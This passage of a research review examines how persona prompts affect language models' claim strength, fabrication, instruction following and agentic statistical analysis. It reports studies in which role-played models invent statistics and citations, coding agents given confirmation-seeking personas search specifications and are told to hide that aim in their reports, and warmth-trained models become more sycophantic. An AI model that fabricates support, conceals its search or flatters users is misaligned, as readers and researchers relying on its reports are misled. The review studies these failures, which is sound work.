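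Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, also improved in the emergency cases and worsened in the routine ones. Abdullahi and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities the models gave the three options, not from any confidence they stated. An expert role can therefore improve the calibration of these probabilities in some settings, but the result doesn't show how the role would affect the wording of an answer.

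The team also tried "bold" and "cautious" versions of the emergency physician. The cautious version of the 72-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-o1 chose emergency care in 72% of cases and the bold version in 69%. The order was reversed in MedGemma-27B, with 85% for the cautious version and 87% for the bold one. These gaps are small, and their direction is too inconsistent to use the words to control how often a model chooses emergency care.

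Part of the trouble may be that "cautious" is ambiguous. A cautious author writes a weaker sentence, but a cautious physician sends a doubtful case to the emergency department, which is the strongest of the three recommendations. A developer who wants restrained claims should probably ask for those directly rather than for a cautious character.

Three clinicians, who were also co-authors, compared replies to patients' questions without knowing which role had produced them. Among judgments made with at least 50% confidence, they preferred the medical roles' replies for safety 77.5% of the time. But they had low confidence in 95.9% of their judgments about the models' reasoning on where to send patients. Even experts may be unable to tell from an explanation whether a role has improved the decision behind it.

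### Roles that add detail

A role can also make an answer more detailed. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o mini's answers to 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5. When a selection system chose the most suitable of 38 roles for each question, expert depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy fell by only 0.05.

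The prompts for those roles also encouraged professional terminology, so the role wasn't the only cause. A shorter prompt such as "You are an expert economist" produced about two-thirds of the gain in depth and half of the loss in clarity. Xiao and colleagues noticed that the longer answers often included extra caveats, so more detail doesn't always mean stronger claims.

When an expert role leads a model to add more detail, it creates more opportunities for unsupported claims. Suppose a model, writing as a cardiologist, summarizes a study of walking and blood pressure and adds that a difference of 3 mmHg lowers the risk of stroke by 8%. The researchers didn't measure strokes, and the model invented the figure. Its sentence about blood pressure could still be accurate, with the right verb and hedge.

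Belem and colleagues' matching step would miss such an addition because it examines only claims that the source contains. RIGOURATE starts from the claims in the output, so it is more likely to catch the addition.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, measured both useful and unsupported detail. They collected real conversations in which a user had given a model a role and a task, then made a second version of each request without the role. In one pair, the only difference was the phrase "as a data scientist". This isolates the effect of the role much better than a comparison in which the prompt also sets a tone.

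Eight models each responded to about 1,340 pairs, and a simulated user continued every conversation for up to five turns. A Qwen model that wasn't shown the role judged the answers against a checklist written for each task, and the team converted the share of items passed into a score from 1 to 5. One of the scores was for non-fabrication, where an answer lost marks for specifics such as statistics, citations or named institutions that the prompt and conversation didn't support.

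The table shows the changes the role produced. The first three columns give the change in score as a percentage of 5. The last gives the change in the percentage of answers that followed every explicit instruction about form, such as a word limit or a ban on commas.

| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable output | Non-fabrication | Strict instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.81 | +13.74 | −2.45 | −24.53 |
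| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.45 | +12.50 | −1.60 | −26.95 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.61 | +12.51 | +0.05 | −27.06 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.27 | +16.08 | −0.67 | −28.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.70 | +10.24 | +0.91 | −20.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.22 | −4.70 | −0.95 | −16.97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.54 | +3.85 | −1.59 | −29.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.02 | +3.83 | −0.84 | −30.14 |

Six of the eight models gave clearly deeper answers when given a role. Llama 3.3 70B's gain was small enough to be due to chance, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were no deeper and were less complete. The data scientist example, a task to predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries, illustrates the added depth. The model described a generic prediction method without the role, but with it warned that the large volumes of fluid usually given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury.

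Non-fabrication scores changed much less. Five models scored significantly worse, GPT-5.4 scored significantly better, and the two largest Qwen models showed no clear change. All eight scored above 4.5 out of 5 with and without a role, so most answers contained little or no unsupported detail.

These averages may understate the problem. When Ji and colleagues had four judges score the same 200 pairs, the drop in non-fabrication scores was smallest with the Qwen judge, at 0.02 points. It was 0.16 with GPT-5.4 and 0.20 with Claude Opus 4.8. In direct comparisons, available for six models, a judge preferred the role's answer on non-fabrication only 22% to 36% of the time. That suggests a consistent difference, though a judge can repeatedly prefer one answer for a minor reason.

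Human ratings of non-fabrication correlated only moderately with the main judge's (0.55 to 0.62), compared with 0.84 to 0.89 for expert depth. The raters mostly disagreed about how much support a detail needed. Ji and colleagues therefore rely on the direction of the non-fabrication result, not its exact size.

### What the unsupported details looked like

Ji and colleagues sorted 321 non-fabrication failures (7.3% of Qwen3.5-397B's answers in a role) by type. Unsupported statistics were the most common, at 32.7%, followed by named people, organizations and other entities at 25.2%. The rest included technical resources, studies, citations and web addresses. The team didn't sort the failures from answers without a role, so these percentages don't show which types a role makes more common.

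Nobody looked up the "unsupported" details, so some may be true. A model might remember a correct statistic that the user hadn't supplied. That could be a good answer to a general question, but in a report of a study's results, it would be a mistake to present the statistic as a finding of the study.

In one extreme case, a user asked for a detailed medical case study with references to images. Without a role, the model refused, partly because the images didn't exist. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote the case study, with precise angles for the patient's hip joints, and later in the conversation it added a journal article with a volume and page numbers. The expert depth score rose from 1 to 5, and the non-fabrication score fell from 5 to 2.6. Some of this contrast comes from the model's willingness to answer at all, because a refusal contains no fabricated details and so gets full marks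 for non-fabrication.

Made-up details can affect the rest of a conversation. In the four Qwen models, scores for avoiding fabrication, measured over the conversation so far, fell by 7 to 8 percentage points between the first and second turns and hadn't recovered by the fifth. A made-up figure in a first draft can easily remain in the final one if the user asks for revisions without questioning it.

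### Why the cost disappears at equal length

Answers in a role were usually longer, and a longer answer has room for more details of every kind. To see how much length mattered, Ji and colleagues studied the Qwen models, whose answers had grown the most. They first kept only pairs in which the role's answer was 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the other answer. They then used a regression on all the pairs to estimate the effect of the role at equal length. The table gives the effects in points on the 1 to 5 scale.

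| Measure | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.965 | +0.459 | +0.357 |
| Complete, usable output | +0.687 | +0.225 | +0.205 |
| Non-fabrication | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.009 |

After adjusting for length, more than a third of the gain in depth remained, so the role did more than make the models wordy. The small loss of non-fabrication almost disappeared, so the role apparently didn't make these models more prone to unsupported claims in a text of a given length.

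A role that makes answers longer can increase the number of unsupported figures in each answer without changing the rate per word. Suppose a model writes an average of one unsupported figure per 1,000 words, with or without a role, and the role lengthens its answers from 500 words to 800. The average number of unsupported figures per answer then rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A comparison of equal lengths of text would correctly find no difference, but it would miss this increase in the answers users receive.

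The role causes the extra length, so length is a mediator, meaning a variable on the path from the cause to the outcome. Adjusting for length shows what the role would do if length were held constant. The unadjusted figure is the right one for predicting what happens when a user simply adds the role.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A longer answer from an expert persona could therefore contain more unsupported claims and make readers less likely to doubt them. Nobody seems to have tested both effects together on research findings.

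The length limit on Qiu and colleagues' persona abstracts left little room for this kind of overstatement, so their experiment may miss some effects an author persona would have on a full discussion section.

### Weaker instruction following

Roles also make models worse at following explicit instructions such as word limits, so setting a limit may not solve the problem. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, the share of answers that met every explicit instruction fell for every model given a role, by 17 to 30 percentage points. The drop was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, from 89.0% to 58.9%, and smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 74.9% to 58.0%.

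This is the firmest result in the study, because a program, not a model, checked whether responses followed the instructions, and both versions of each request contained identical instructions. The odds of following an instruction in a role were about an eighth of the odds without a role, both before and after adjustment for length, so length doesn't explain the decline.

The largest losses were on instructions that apply throughout the text, such as word limits, required keywords and forbidden words. Losses were smaller on instructions about titles and section labels. One user asked for a search pattern to find mentions of a type of salary payment in German text, and banned commas from the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern and passed. As an "analyst", it failed because it added four commas in the text around the pattern, which included an introduction and a note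 explaining that the pattern contained no commas, as instructed.

The model applied the ban to the pattern but did not follow it in its own explanation. An instruction to keep every caveat or avoid causal verbs must also hold throughout a text, so anyone who uses one to restrain a persona should test the instruction and the persona together.

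## When the persona changes the analysis before the writing

Qiu and colleagues gave every persona the same finished results to write up. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can write and run their own programs, so they can do the statistics as well as the writing. Two agents with the same data can then get different results, and each can report its own accurately.

Suppose an agent gets the raw records of the walking study. It must decide whether to adjust for income as well as smoking, whether to leave out people who take blood pressure medication, and whether someone who walks twice a week counts as a walker. One complete set of such choices is a specification. If the agent tries 100 specifications, the difference between walkers and drivers might range from 1 to 5 mmHg. An enthusiast reports 5 and a skeptic reports 1. Both use careful verbs, give the right confidence interval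 and point out that the study was observational, but neither mentions the other 99 specifications.

RIGOURATE would pass both reports, since each matches its own evidence. A reader would need to know the results of other reasonable analyses of the same data to see that either report is misleading.

Human researchers have the same freedom. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and a later analysis linked researchers' views on immigration to what they reported.

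### Analysts who doubt, believe or seek confirmation

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested whether a persona has a similar influence on an agent. They used three datasets, each with a question:

- Do soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin?
- Does AI assistance make programmers take longer over a task?
- Do people who watch more TV news have policy positions that fit their ideology more closely?

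For each question, Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate, so that agents couldn't disagree just because they measured different things. The agents made the other choices themselves, such as how to clean the data and what to adjust for. Each agent then judged whether its analysis supported the hypothesis.

The neutral persona was an expert statistician with a PhD, so even the baseline had a role. A skeptical persona suspected the hypothesis was false, and an enthusiastic one was already convinced it was true. Two confirmation-seeking personas had instructions to search for the most supportive analysis that a critic might still accept. The stronger version also included an instruction to keep this aim out of the report.

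Across 4,946 runs, four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3) supported the hypothesis more often with the strongly confirmation-seeking persona than with the skeptical one. The difference was 34 percentage points on the TV news question and 66 points on the programming question. All four models showed the same trend.

The persona's belief alone had a much smaller effect. The skeptic and the enthusiast differed modestly, and their p-values were mostly indistinguishable from the neutral persona's.

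The comparison between believing and seeking confirmation isn't perfectly even. The skeptic and enthusiast prompts each added a paragraph to the neutral prompt, while the confirmation-seeking personas had a different prompt altogether. The enthusiast's paragraph also included a reminder to follow sound practice and be open about how strong the evidence was, which may have weakened that persona's effect.

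Some of the 34 to 66 points may also come from ordinary overstatement. An AI auditor that read the full record of every run found that the confirmation-seeking personas searched through specifications and overclaimed far more often than the others.

The auditor passed 3,303 runs (67%). It rejected 21% to 23% of runs by the neutral, skeptical and enthusiastic personas, and 53% and 57% of runs by the two confirmation-seeking ones. Among the runs that passed, the gaps between personas were smaller but did not disappear. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own runs, the lowest rate for any analyst, which may reflect better work or leniency toward its own analyses.

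### Opposing beliefs and 100 specifications

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that belief had a much larger effect. They picked four questions on which researchers disagree: what immigration does to support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good or bad for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether body mass index depends on the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria. For each question, they wrote two personas with opposing beliefs and assigned each to 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Every persona's prompt told the agent to analyze the data rigorously, and none asked for a particular result.

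In each of ten rounds, each agent fitted ten specifications, reviewed its results so far and decided what to try next. At the end, it chose one of its 100 specifications as its main finding.

The immigration estimates measure how much support for welfare programs changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The pro-immigration agents' estimates were on average 0.020 higher (2 percentage points of support) than the anti-immigration agents' estimates. Among 42 human teams with a stated view who had analyzed the same survey, the gap was 0.028.

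The agents disagreed far more than the human teams about statistical significance. Their z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) differed by 5.7 between the two personas, compared with 0.6 between the two groups of human teams. A large z-statistic gives an author an apparently good reason to state a claim with certainty.

Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two personas' results still differed by 0.008. Both personas analyzed the same data, so their choices must account for the gap in both this experiment and the original. The real data probably just gave them a wider range of results to choose from.

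The personas also diverged in the expected direction on the other three questions. The team found similar gaps when it replaced Claude Code with Codex running GPT-5.4, and when it specified in advance which quantity to estimate, as Bertran and colleagues had done.

### Exploration and selection

Since the agents logged every specification, Miao and colleagues could trace where the gap came from. They divided it into two parts:

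- exploration = gap in round 10 − gap in round 1
- selection = gap between the final choices − gap in round 10

In an invented example, the two personas' average estimates differ by 0.001 in round 1 and 0.009 in round 10, and their final choices differ by 0.020. Exploration then contributes 0.008 (0.009 − 0.001) and selection contributes 0.011 (0.020 − 0.009).

In the real experiment, the gap was close to zero in round 1 on all four questions. It grew steadily as the agents decided what to try next, and grew again when they chose a main finding. Both increases were substantial on every question. Their exact sizes depend on which rounds the final choices are compared with, because an agent could choose its final specification from any round. Comparing the final choices with the average of all ten rounds would attribute more of the gap to selection, since the earlier rounds had smaller gaps.

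The agents' choice between two reasonable measures of immigration shows how exploration worked. Specifications that used the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) mostly gave negative estimates, while those that used the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The odds of using flows were 2.2 times as high for the pro-immigration agents as for the anti-immigration agents.

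The agents' notes show them reading the same result differently. Two agents with opposing personas found much the same small negative association in a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted it, and decided to control for them. (Across all specifications, that control made a positive estimate slightly less likely, so questioning an unwelcome result doesn't always produce a welcome one.)

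### What the reviewers could see

Miao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check the 160 final analyses for major errors, after another agent had repaired problems with their standard errors and tests. It passed 137 of them (86%), and the pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing personas. The gaps reported above include only the analyses that passed. Human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field also judged 40 of the analyses. Each was judged by three reviewers, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%).

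These pass rates are weak evidence that the analyses were sound. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 verdicts, or 70%. If GPT-5.4 also passed about 86% of that sample, two reviewers passing analyses at random at these rates would agree about as often. Miao and colleagues prefer a measure designed for lopsided verdicts, on which GPT-5.4 and the human majority scored 0.52 out of 1. The human reviewers scored only 0.30 with one another on the same measure, so they did not reliably agree on which analyses were flawed.

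The reviewers also had little chance of noticing selection, because they saw a summary of the chosen specification and none of the other 99. Bertran and colleagues' auditor, which could read the whole search, rejected the confirmation-seeking personas more than twice as often as the rest. Those personas behaved more blatantly than Miao and colleagues' agents, so access to the search isn't the only difference between the two studies.

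### Whether belief alone is enough

Miao and colleagues conclude that a belief is enough to steer an analysis, while Bertran and colleagues found that it had only a modest effect. According to Miao and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) found that explicit prompting could push agents to inflate their estimates, but that framing the question in one direction made little difference. (To p-hack is to keep trying analyses until one gives a significant result.)

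In a third experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues used the same immigration data as Miao and colleagues. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each per prompt. At the start of one prompt, they told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The agents' methods shifted somewhat, but the average estimate barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. The number of runs that concluded in favor of the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance.

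| | Bertran and colleagues | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs compared | Doubt and conviction | Two opposing beliefs | One belief and none |
| Length of search | Up to the agent, within 60 minutes | 100 specifications | Up to the agent; with no belief, 53 on average for Claude Code and 18 for Codex |
| Outcome | Verdict and p-value | Estimate from one chosen specification | Average of all estimates, and verdict |
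| Effect of belief | Modest | Large | None detected |

The length of the search probably explains part of the disagreement. In Miao and colleagues' data, the personas hardly differed after ten specifications, so a one-round version of their experiment would have found little effect of belief. But a long search isn't enough to produce the effect, since Claude Code ran dozens of specifications for Alizadeh and colleagues and its average estimate didn't change.

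The outcome measure matters too. If an agent runs 50 specifications and headlines the most favorable one, the average of the 50 may hardly change. Alizadeh and colleagues measured the average, which would not reflect that choice, whereas Miao and colleagues measured the estimate that the agent chose. The verdicts could have revealed such a choice, but with 20 runs per prompt, only a large shift would stand out from chance.

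Besides stating a belief in the prompts, Miao and colleagues told agents to recall their perspective at the start of every round, and told the opposing personas to trust their own judgment about which findings were most credible and important. An agent could take that as permission to prefer the results it liked.

Differences between models are a less likely explanation, because Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with models from two companies, and Alizadeh and colleagues found no effect with newer models from the same two companies. But nobody has tested the same model with both procedures.

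The experiments are therefore compatible. Stating a belief once seems to have little effect on an ordinary analysis, but repeating it throughout the prompt can have a large effect when the agent searches for a long time and then reports a single result. Rerunning the ten rounds without the reminders would show how much of the effect came from them.

### A verdict that changed while the estimates did not

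In their last prompt, Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to try other defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code then reached a verdict in favor of the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. But the share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Codex's favorable verdicts rose only from 3 to 5.

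Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the prompt biased Claude Code's interpretation but not its estimation. The results are also consistent with the agent selecting estimates that supported the hypothesis. Under the neutral prompt, an average Claude Code run already contained about ten significantly negative estimates among its 53, so an agent looking for support could pick one without running anything new. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could give a neutral model each run's full set of estimates and ask for a verdict. If the neutral model didn't support the hypothesis, the original agent must have ignored or misread most of its own results.

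The paper attributes the change in verdicts to missing decision rules. Of the 20 plans that Claude Code wrote under this prompt, 12 never specified what would count as support, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in a favorable verdict. But having a rule wasn't enough to prevent a favorable verdict when the agent had instructions to find support. Since 18 of the 20 runs were favorable, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have been, compared with none of the 11 runs with a rule under the neutral prompt.

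### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a statistic for results that an author may have picked from many. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be under the chosen analysis if there were no effect. The m-value (short for multiverse value) measures how unusual the result is compared with the results of other analyses that someone could reasonably have run on the same data.

Suppose there are 100 plausible analyses of the walking data, and 3 of them give a difference of 5 mmHg or more. A paper that reports 5 mmHg then has an m-value of about 0.03. Its p-value might be tiny, but 97 of the 100 analyses would have given a smaller difference. If 50 of the analyses give 3 mmHg or more, a paper that reports 3 mmHg has an m-value of 0.5, so its result is typical.

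This is the one-sided version, which suits a claim with a direction chosen in advance. For a result that could have been extreme in either direction, Miao and colleagues double the smaller tail:

m(t) = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)}

Here t is the reported result and T is the result of a plausible analysis drawn at random. By this formula, the paper reporting 5 mmHg has an m-value of 0.06. Both this figure and the one-sided 0.03 are estimates. With 100 independent analyses, the one-sided estimate has a standard error of about 0.017, so the true value could easily be 0.01 or 0.06.

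Plausible analyses are hard to find because human researchers rarely record everything they try. Miao and colleagues use a method called Agentic Bootstrap to generate them with agents. For the immigration question, they ran 20 agents for each of three personas (pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral) and kept the 4,392 specifications that passed review. The whole set cost about $100.

They then calculated two-sided m-values for 897 specifications reported by the 42 human teams. If these results had been drawn at random from the agents' set, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' and 16.7% of the agents' had an m-value below 0.05.

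Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting, but people may just analyze data in ways that agents seldom do. Miao and colleagues report that about 80% of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that also appeared in the agents' set, but the samples, controls and measures could still differ widely. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the sampled human teams used a multilevel model that groups respondents by country and year, compared with 5% of Claude Code runs and no Codex runs. A difference like that could put a human result in the tail without any selective reporting.

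### What an m-value can and cannot detect

A low m-value can alert readers to a result that most other analyses wouldn't have produced, even when the reported analysis has no visible fault. It doesn't show that anyone searched for the result, because even if every author picked an analysis at random, 5% of them would have an m-value below 0.05.

It also doesn't show that the result is wrong. If most of the plausible analyses ignored smoking, the one that adjusted for it might be both an outlier and the best analysis. It would be worse if all the agents overlooked smoking, because their shared mistake would make a biased estimate look typical and give it a reassuring m-value.

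Someone could manipulate the reference set by adding personas that produce extreme analyses until a doubtful claim looked ordinary. Changing the model made little difference for the immigration question, where m-values based on Codex's specifications ranked the human results in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93). That is encouraging, but it doesn't test a deliberately skewed choice of personas.

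The m-value's main limitation for studying claim strength is that it applies only to the number, not to the sentence reporting it. "Walkers had blood pressure 3 mmHg lower" and "walking lowers blood pressure by 3 mmHg" have the same m-value, although the second presents a correlation as a cause. An agent could choose a typical specification and still overstate what the result means.

A spread of results also doesn't determine what an author should claim. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, raises this problem for analyses that report many specifications at once, and warns that a lot of nuance could be lost when an author turns the results into a claim. In the immigration data, 71% of the agents' specifications gave a negative estimate. An author could fairly describe that as leaning negative or as a sign that the answer depends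 on the method, and a persona could influence the choice.

### Disclosing the prompts and the runs

Bertran and colleagues argue that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis should disclose the exact prompts, code and data, and show how the results vary across specifications. Readers could then see any persona or instruction that the report leaves out. This is especially useful when the prompt includes an instruction not to mention the agent's aim.

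A researcher can use a neutral prompt, run the agent several times, and publish only a favorable report, and the prompt would not reveal the selection. Under Alizadeh and colleagues' neutral prompt, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs. At that rate, someone who ran it ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one favorable report. Miao and colleagues' runs took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68 each, so ten would cost less than $20. Disclosure therefore needs to include the number of runs and what the agent reported in each.

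## Why a persona moves claim strength

In experiments so far, personas changed wording, stated confidence, detail and even statistical results, but most of those experiments can't show why. There are at least four possible causes, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Obedience: the prompt asks for a bold or careful tone, and the model complies | A job title with no tone instruction has little effect |
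| Convention: the model reproduces how such authors usually write | A job title alone shifts the wording towards that profession's habits |
| Preference training: training rewards decisive answers and penalizes hedges | Hedges become rarer after this training, whatever the persona |
| Character: the persona changes more than the model's style | Factual accuracy and agreement with users change along with the wording |

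These causes don't exclude one another, and several could affect the same abstract.

### Obedience to a requested tone

Qiu and colleagues' postdoc prompt ruled out bold claims, so we would expect few of them in the postdoc's abstracts. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a small study by a high school student, measures the effect of a request about tone without any persona. The student put 100 questions, half factual and half matters of opinion, to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each question appeared in three forms: alone, with an invitation to add caveats, and with a demand for "a straight answer".

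GPT-4o-mini scored the hedging in each response from 0 to 4. On opinion questions, the average was 2.38 with the invitation, 1.59 for the question alone and 0.43 with the demand, almost three-quarters lower than for the question alone. Factual questions drew almost no hedging to begin with (0.07).

The study measured the style of the answers, not their accuracy, and each model answered each prompt only once. A model can also move a hedge to later in its response instead of dropping it. In one response, Claude Haiku 4.5 stated flatly that eating meat is unethical, then added that its unqualified answer had been misleading.

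Obedience is therefore enough to produce large changes, but it can't explain every persona effect. In experiments by Ji and colleagues and by Abdullahi and colleagues, short role prompts changed models' answers without requesting a tone. Neither study measured claim strength, though, so obedience could still explain most of the differences between Qiu and colleagues' personas.

### Conventions learned from human writing

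Language models learn from human text, including papers, press releases and news stories. A prompt that mentions a journalist may therefore make journalistic wording more probable, even if it doesn't ask for confident claims. Belem and colleagues suggest this as one reason models distort certainty, since science journalism often drops hedges, while radiologists have established ways of expressing degrees of doubt.

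They tested another explanation, that models strengthen claims they already accept and weaken ones they doubt. For each scientific finding, they asked the model for its view and combined its stance and certainty into one score. They then compared this score with how the model had changed the finding's certainty when rewriting it.

The correlation was about −0.1 on Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. This means that, ignoring ties, the finding the model supported more was also the one it strengthened more in about 45% of pairs, slightly less often than chance. Prior belief therefore explains little of the distortion, at least when belief is measured by asking the model. The test didn't involve a change of persona, so beliefs that come with a persona could still have an effect.

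Another test concerned the randomness in how models choose words. Models normally pick each word at random, in proportion to its probability. If a model gives "show" a 45% chance and "suggest" a 35% chance after "the results", it will write "suggest" about a third of the time. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, so the model would write "show" every time.

Greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes made findings sound more certain. The inflation evidently doesn't come from random word choice. Researchers often use greedy decoding to make experiments repeatable, so they may measure more inflation than users see under ordinary settings.

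Neither test shows why models prefer stronger wording. Learned convention and preference training could both make "show" more probable than "suggest". To separate these two causes, researchers need to examine base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained on human preferences.

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how far the model's preference between two answers moved. They tested seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where each pair was a base model and a later version with further training.

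The base models already responded to personas. Later training mostly kept the direction of these effects but changed their average size to between 0.76 and 4.96 times the original. Preference training can't have caused effects that existed before it, which supports the convention explanation for personas in general. However, choosing between two answers is very different from writing an abstract.

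What a model has learned about a group may also be wrong. In a comparison with US surveys, the trained models got the direction of differences between human groups right only 57% to 70% of the time, while guessing would get about 50%. Two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time. A statistician persona may therefore reproduce a stereotype of statisticians. Researchers could check this by comparing its abstracts with ones that real statisticians wrote about similar results.

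### Preference training and the penalty on hedges

Developers usually train a chatbot further after it has learned to predict text. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses and choose the one they prefer, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to reject hedged answers, the chatbot learns to hedge less.

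In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared three GPT-3 models and several versions of LLaMA-2, all from 2023 or earlier, at different stages of training. When asked to indicate their confidence, the models used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty before RLHF, and the reverse after it.

The team also tested an open reward model on answers to questions about capital cities. The model scored plain statements highest, at 4.03 on average, followed by answers with an expression of certainty ("I'm sure it's") at 0.82 and hedged answers at −1.86.

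The human choices behind the reward model had a similar but much weaker pattern. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the texts people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, and expressions of certainty appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%. People seem to have disliked hedges without particularly liking emphasis. That bias would change "may lower" to "lowers" but wouldn't add "definitely".

Newer work has found the same bias in other reward models. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model tested preferred direct wrong answers over hedged ones. Their accuracy at recognizing correct answers fell by an average of 22.6% when those answers expressed uncertainty.

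Some training rewards guessing even when no human rater prefers confident answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies the same argument to reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, and cites earlier studies in which models became overconfident after such training.

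Preference training can also increase hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the effect of training LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on pairs of responses that a language model had rated. Across three benchmarks, phrases such as "appears to be" became 2.1 times as common and those such as "seems to be" 4.1 times as common. Whether training increases or reduces hedging apparently depends on what the raters reward, which could be one reason GPT-6 Astra hedges so much more than GPT-4o in Liao and colleagues' experiments.

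Preference training explains baseline drift better than it explains persona effects. If training makes every response more decisive by the same amount, the difference between the neutral text and the persona's text stays the same. Preference training could still explain why Qiu and colleagues found restraint harder to produce than boldness.

Training could also make persona effects larger or smaller. Zhou, Liu and colleagues followed three models through supervised training, in which a model imitates example responses, and then through a form of preference training. Supervised training changed some persona effects much more than others. Preference training seems to have done more to scale the existing differences between personas than to create new ones, since multiplying all the effects by a single number approximated its results fairly well.

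Belem and colleagues don't claim to show that preference training causes certainty distortion. The missing experiment would compare how a base model, a supervised model and a preference-trained model from the same family rewrite the same findings, with and without personas.

### Training a model to be warm

A persona could also affect behavior unrelated to writing style. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) provide the best evidence that a change of manner can do this, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They instructed GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations warmer in style while preserving their meaning and facts, then trained five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on the rewritten responses.

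The warm models made more mistakes on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The paper's abstract gives an increase in error rates of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the averages in the results are mostly lower. The mean increase was 7.43 points on the original questions and 11 points when users stated a false belief. The larger figures probably describe particular models and conditions. An increase of 7 points is still large when the original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to agree with false beliefs.

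Several checks suggest that warmth itself was responsible:

- Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, direct style had error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the originals.
- The warm models' responses were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
- On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

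The training was meant to change only the style of the responses, but the models' answers also became less accurate. A developer who trains a model to sound like an enthusiastic science promoter should therefore check the accuracy of its answers as well as their style. The study scored answers as right or wrong and didn't measure hedging, so it doesn't show how such training affects claim strength.

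### Why a prompt differs from training

Training a trait into a model changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The trait then appears in every conversation, and deleting a sentence from the prompt doesn't remove it. Training may also strengthen habits that go with the trait in human writing. People who write warmly often avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns warmth from their text might also learn to avoid disagreement.

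A persona prompt doesn't change the model's weights. It affects one conversation, and other instructions in the same prompt can counteract it. Ibrahim and colleagues also put their warmth instructions in the prompts of three models they hadn't trained. Accuracy again tended to fall, but the drops were smaller and less consistent across models and tasks. Qwen 2.5 32B had the largest drop, as much as 14 points when users stated a false belief.

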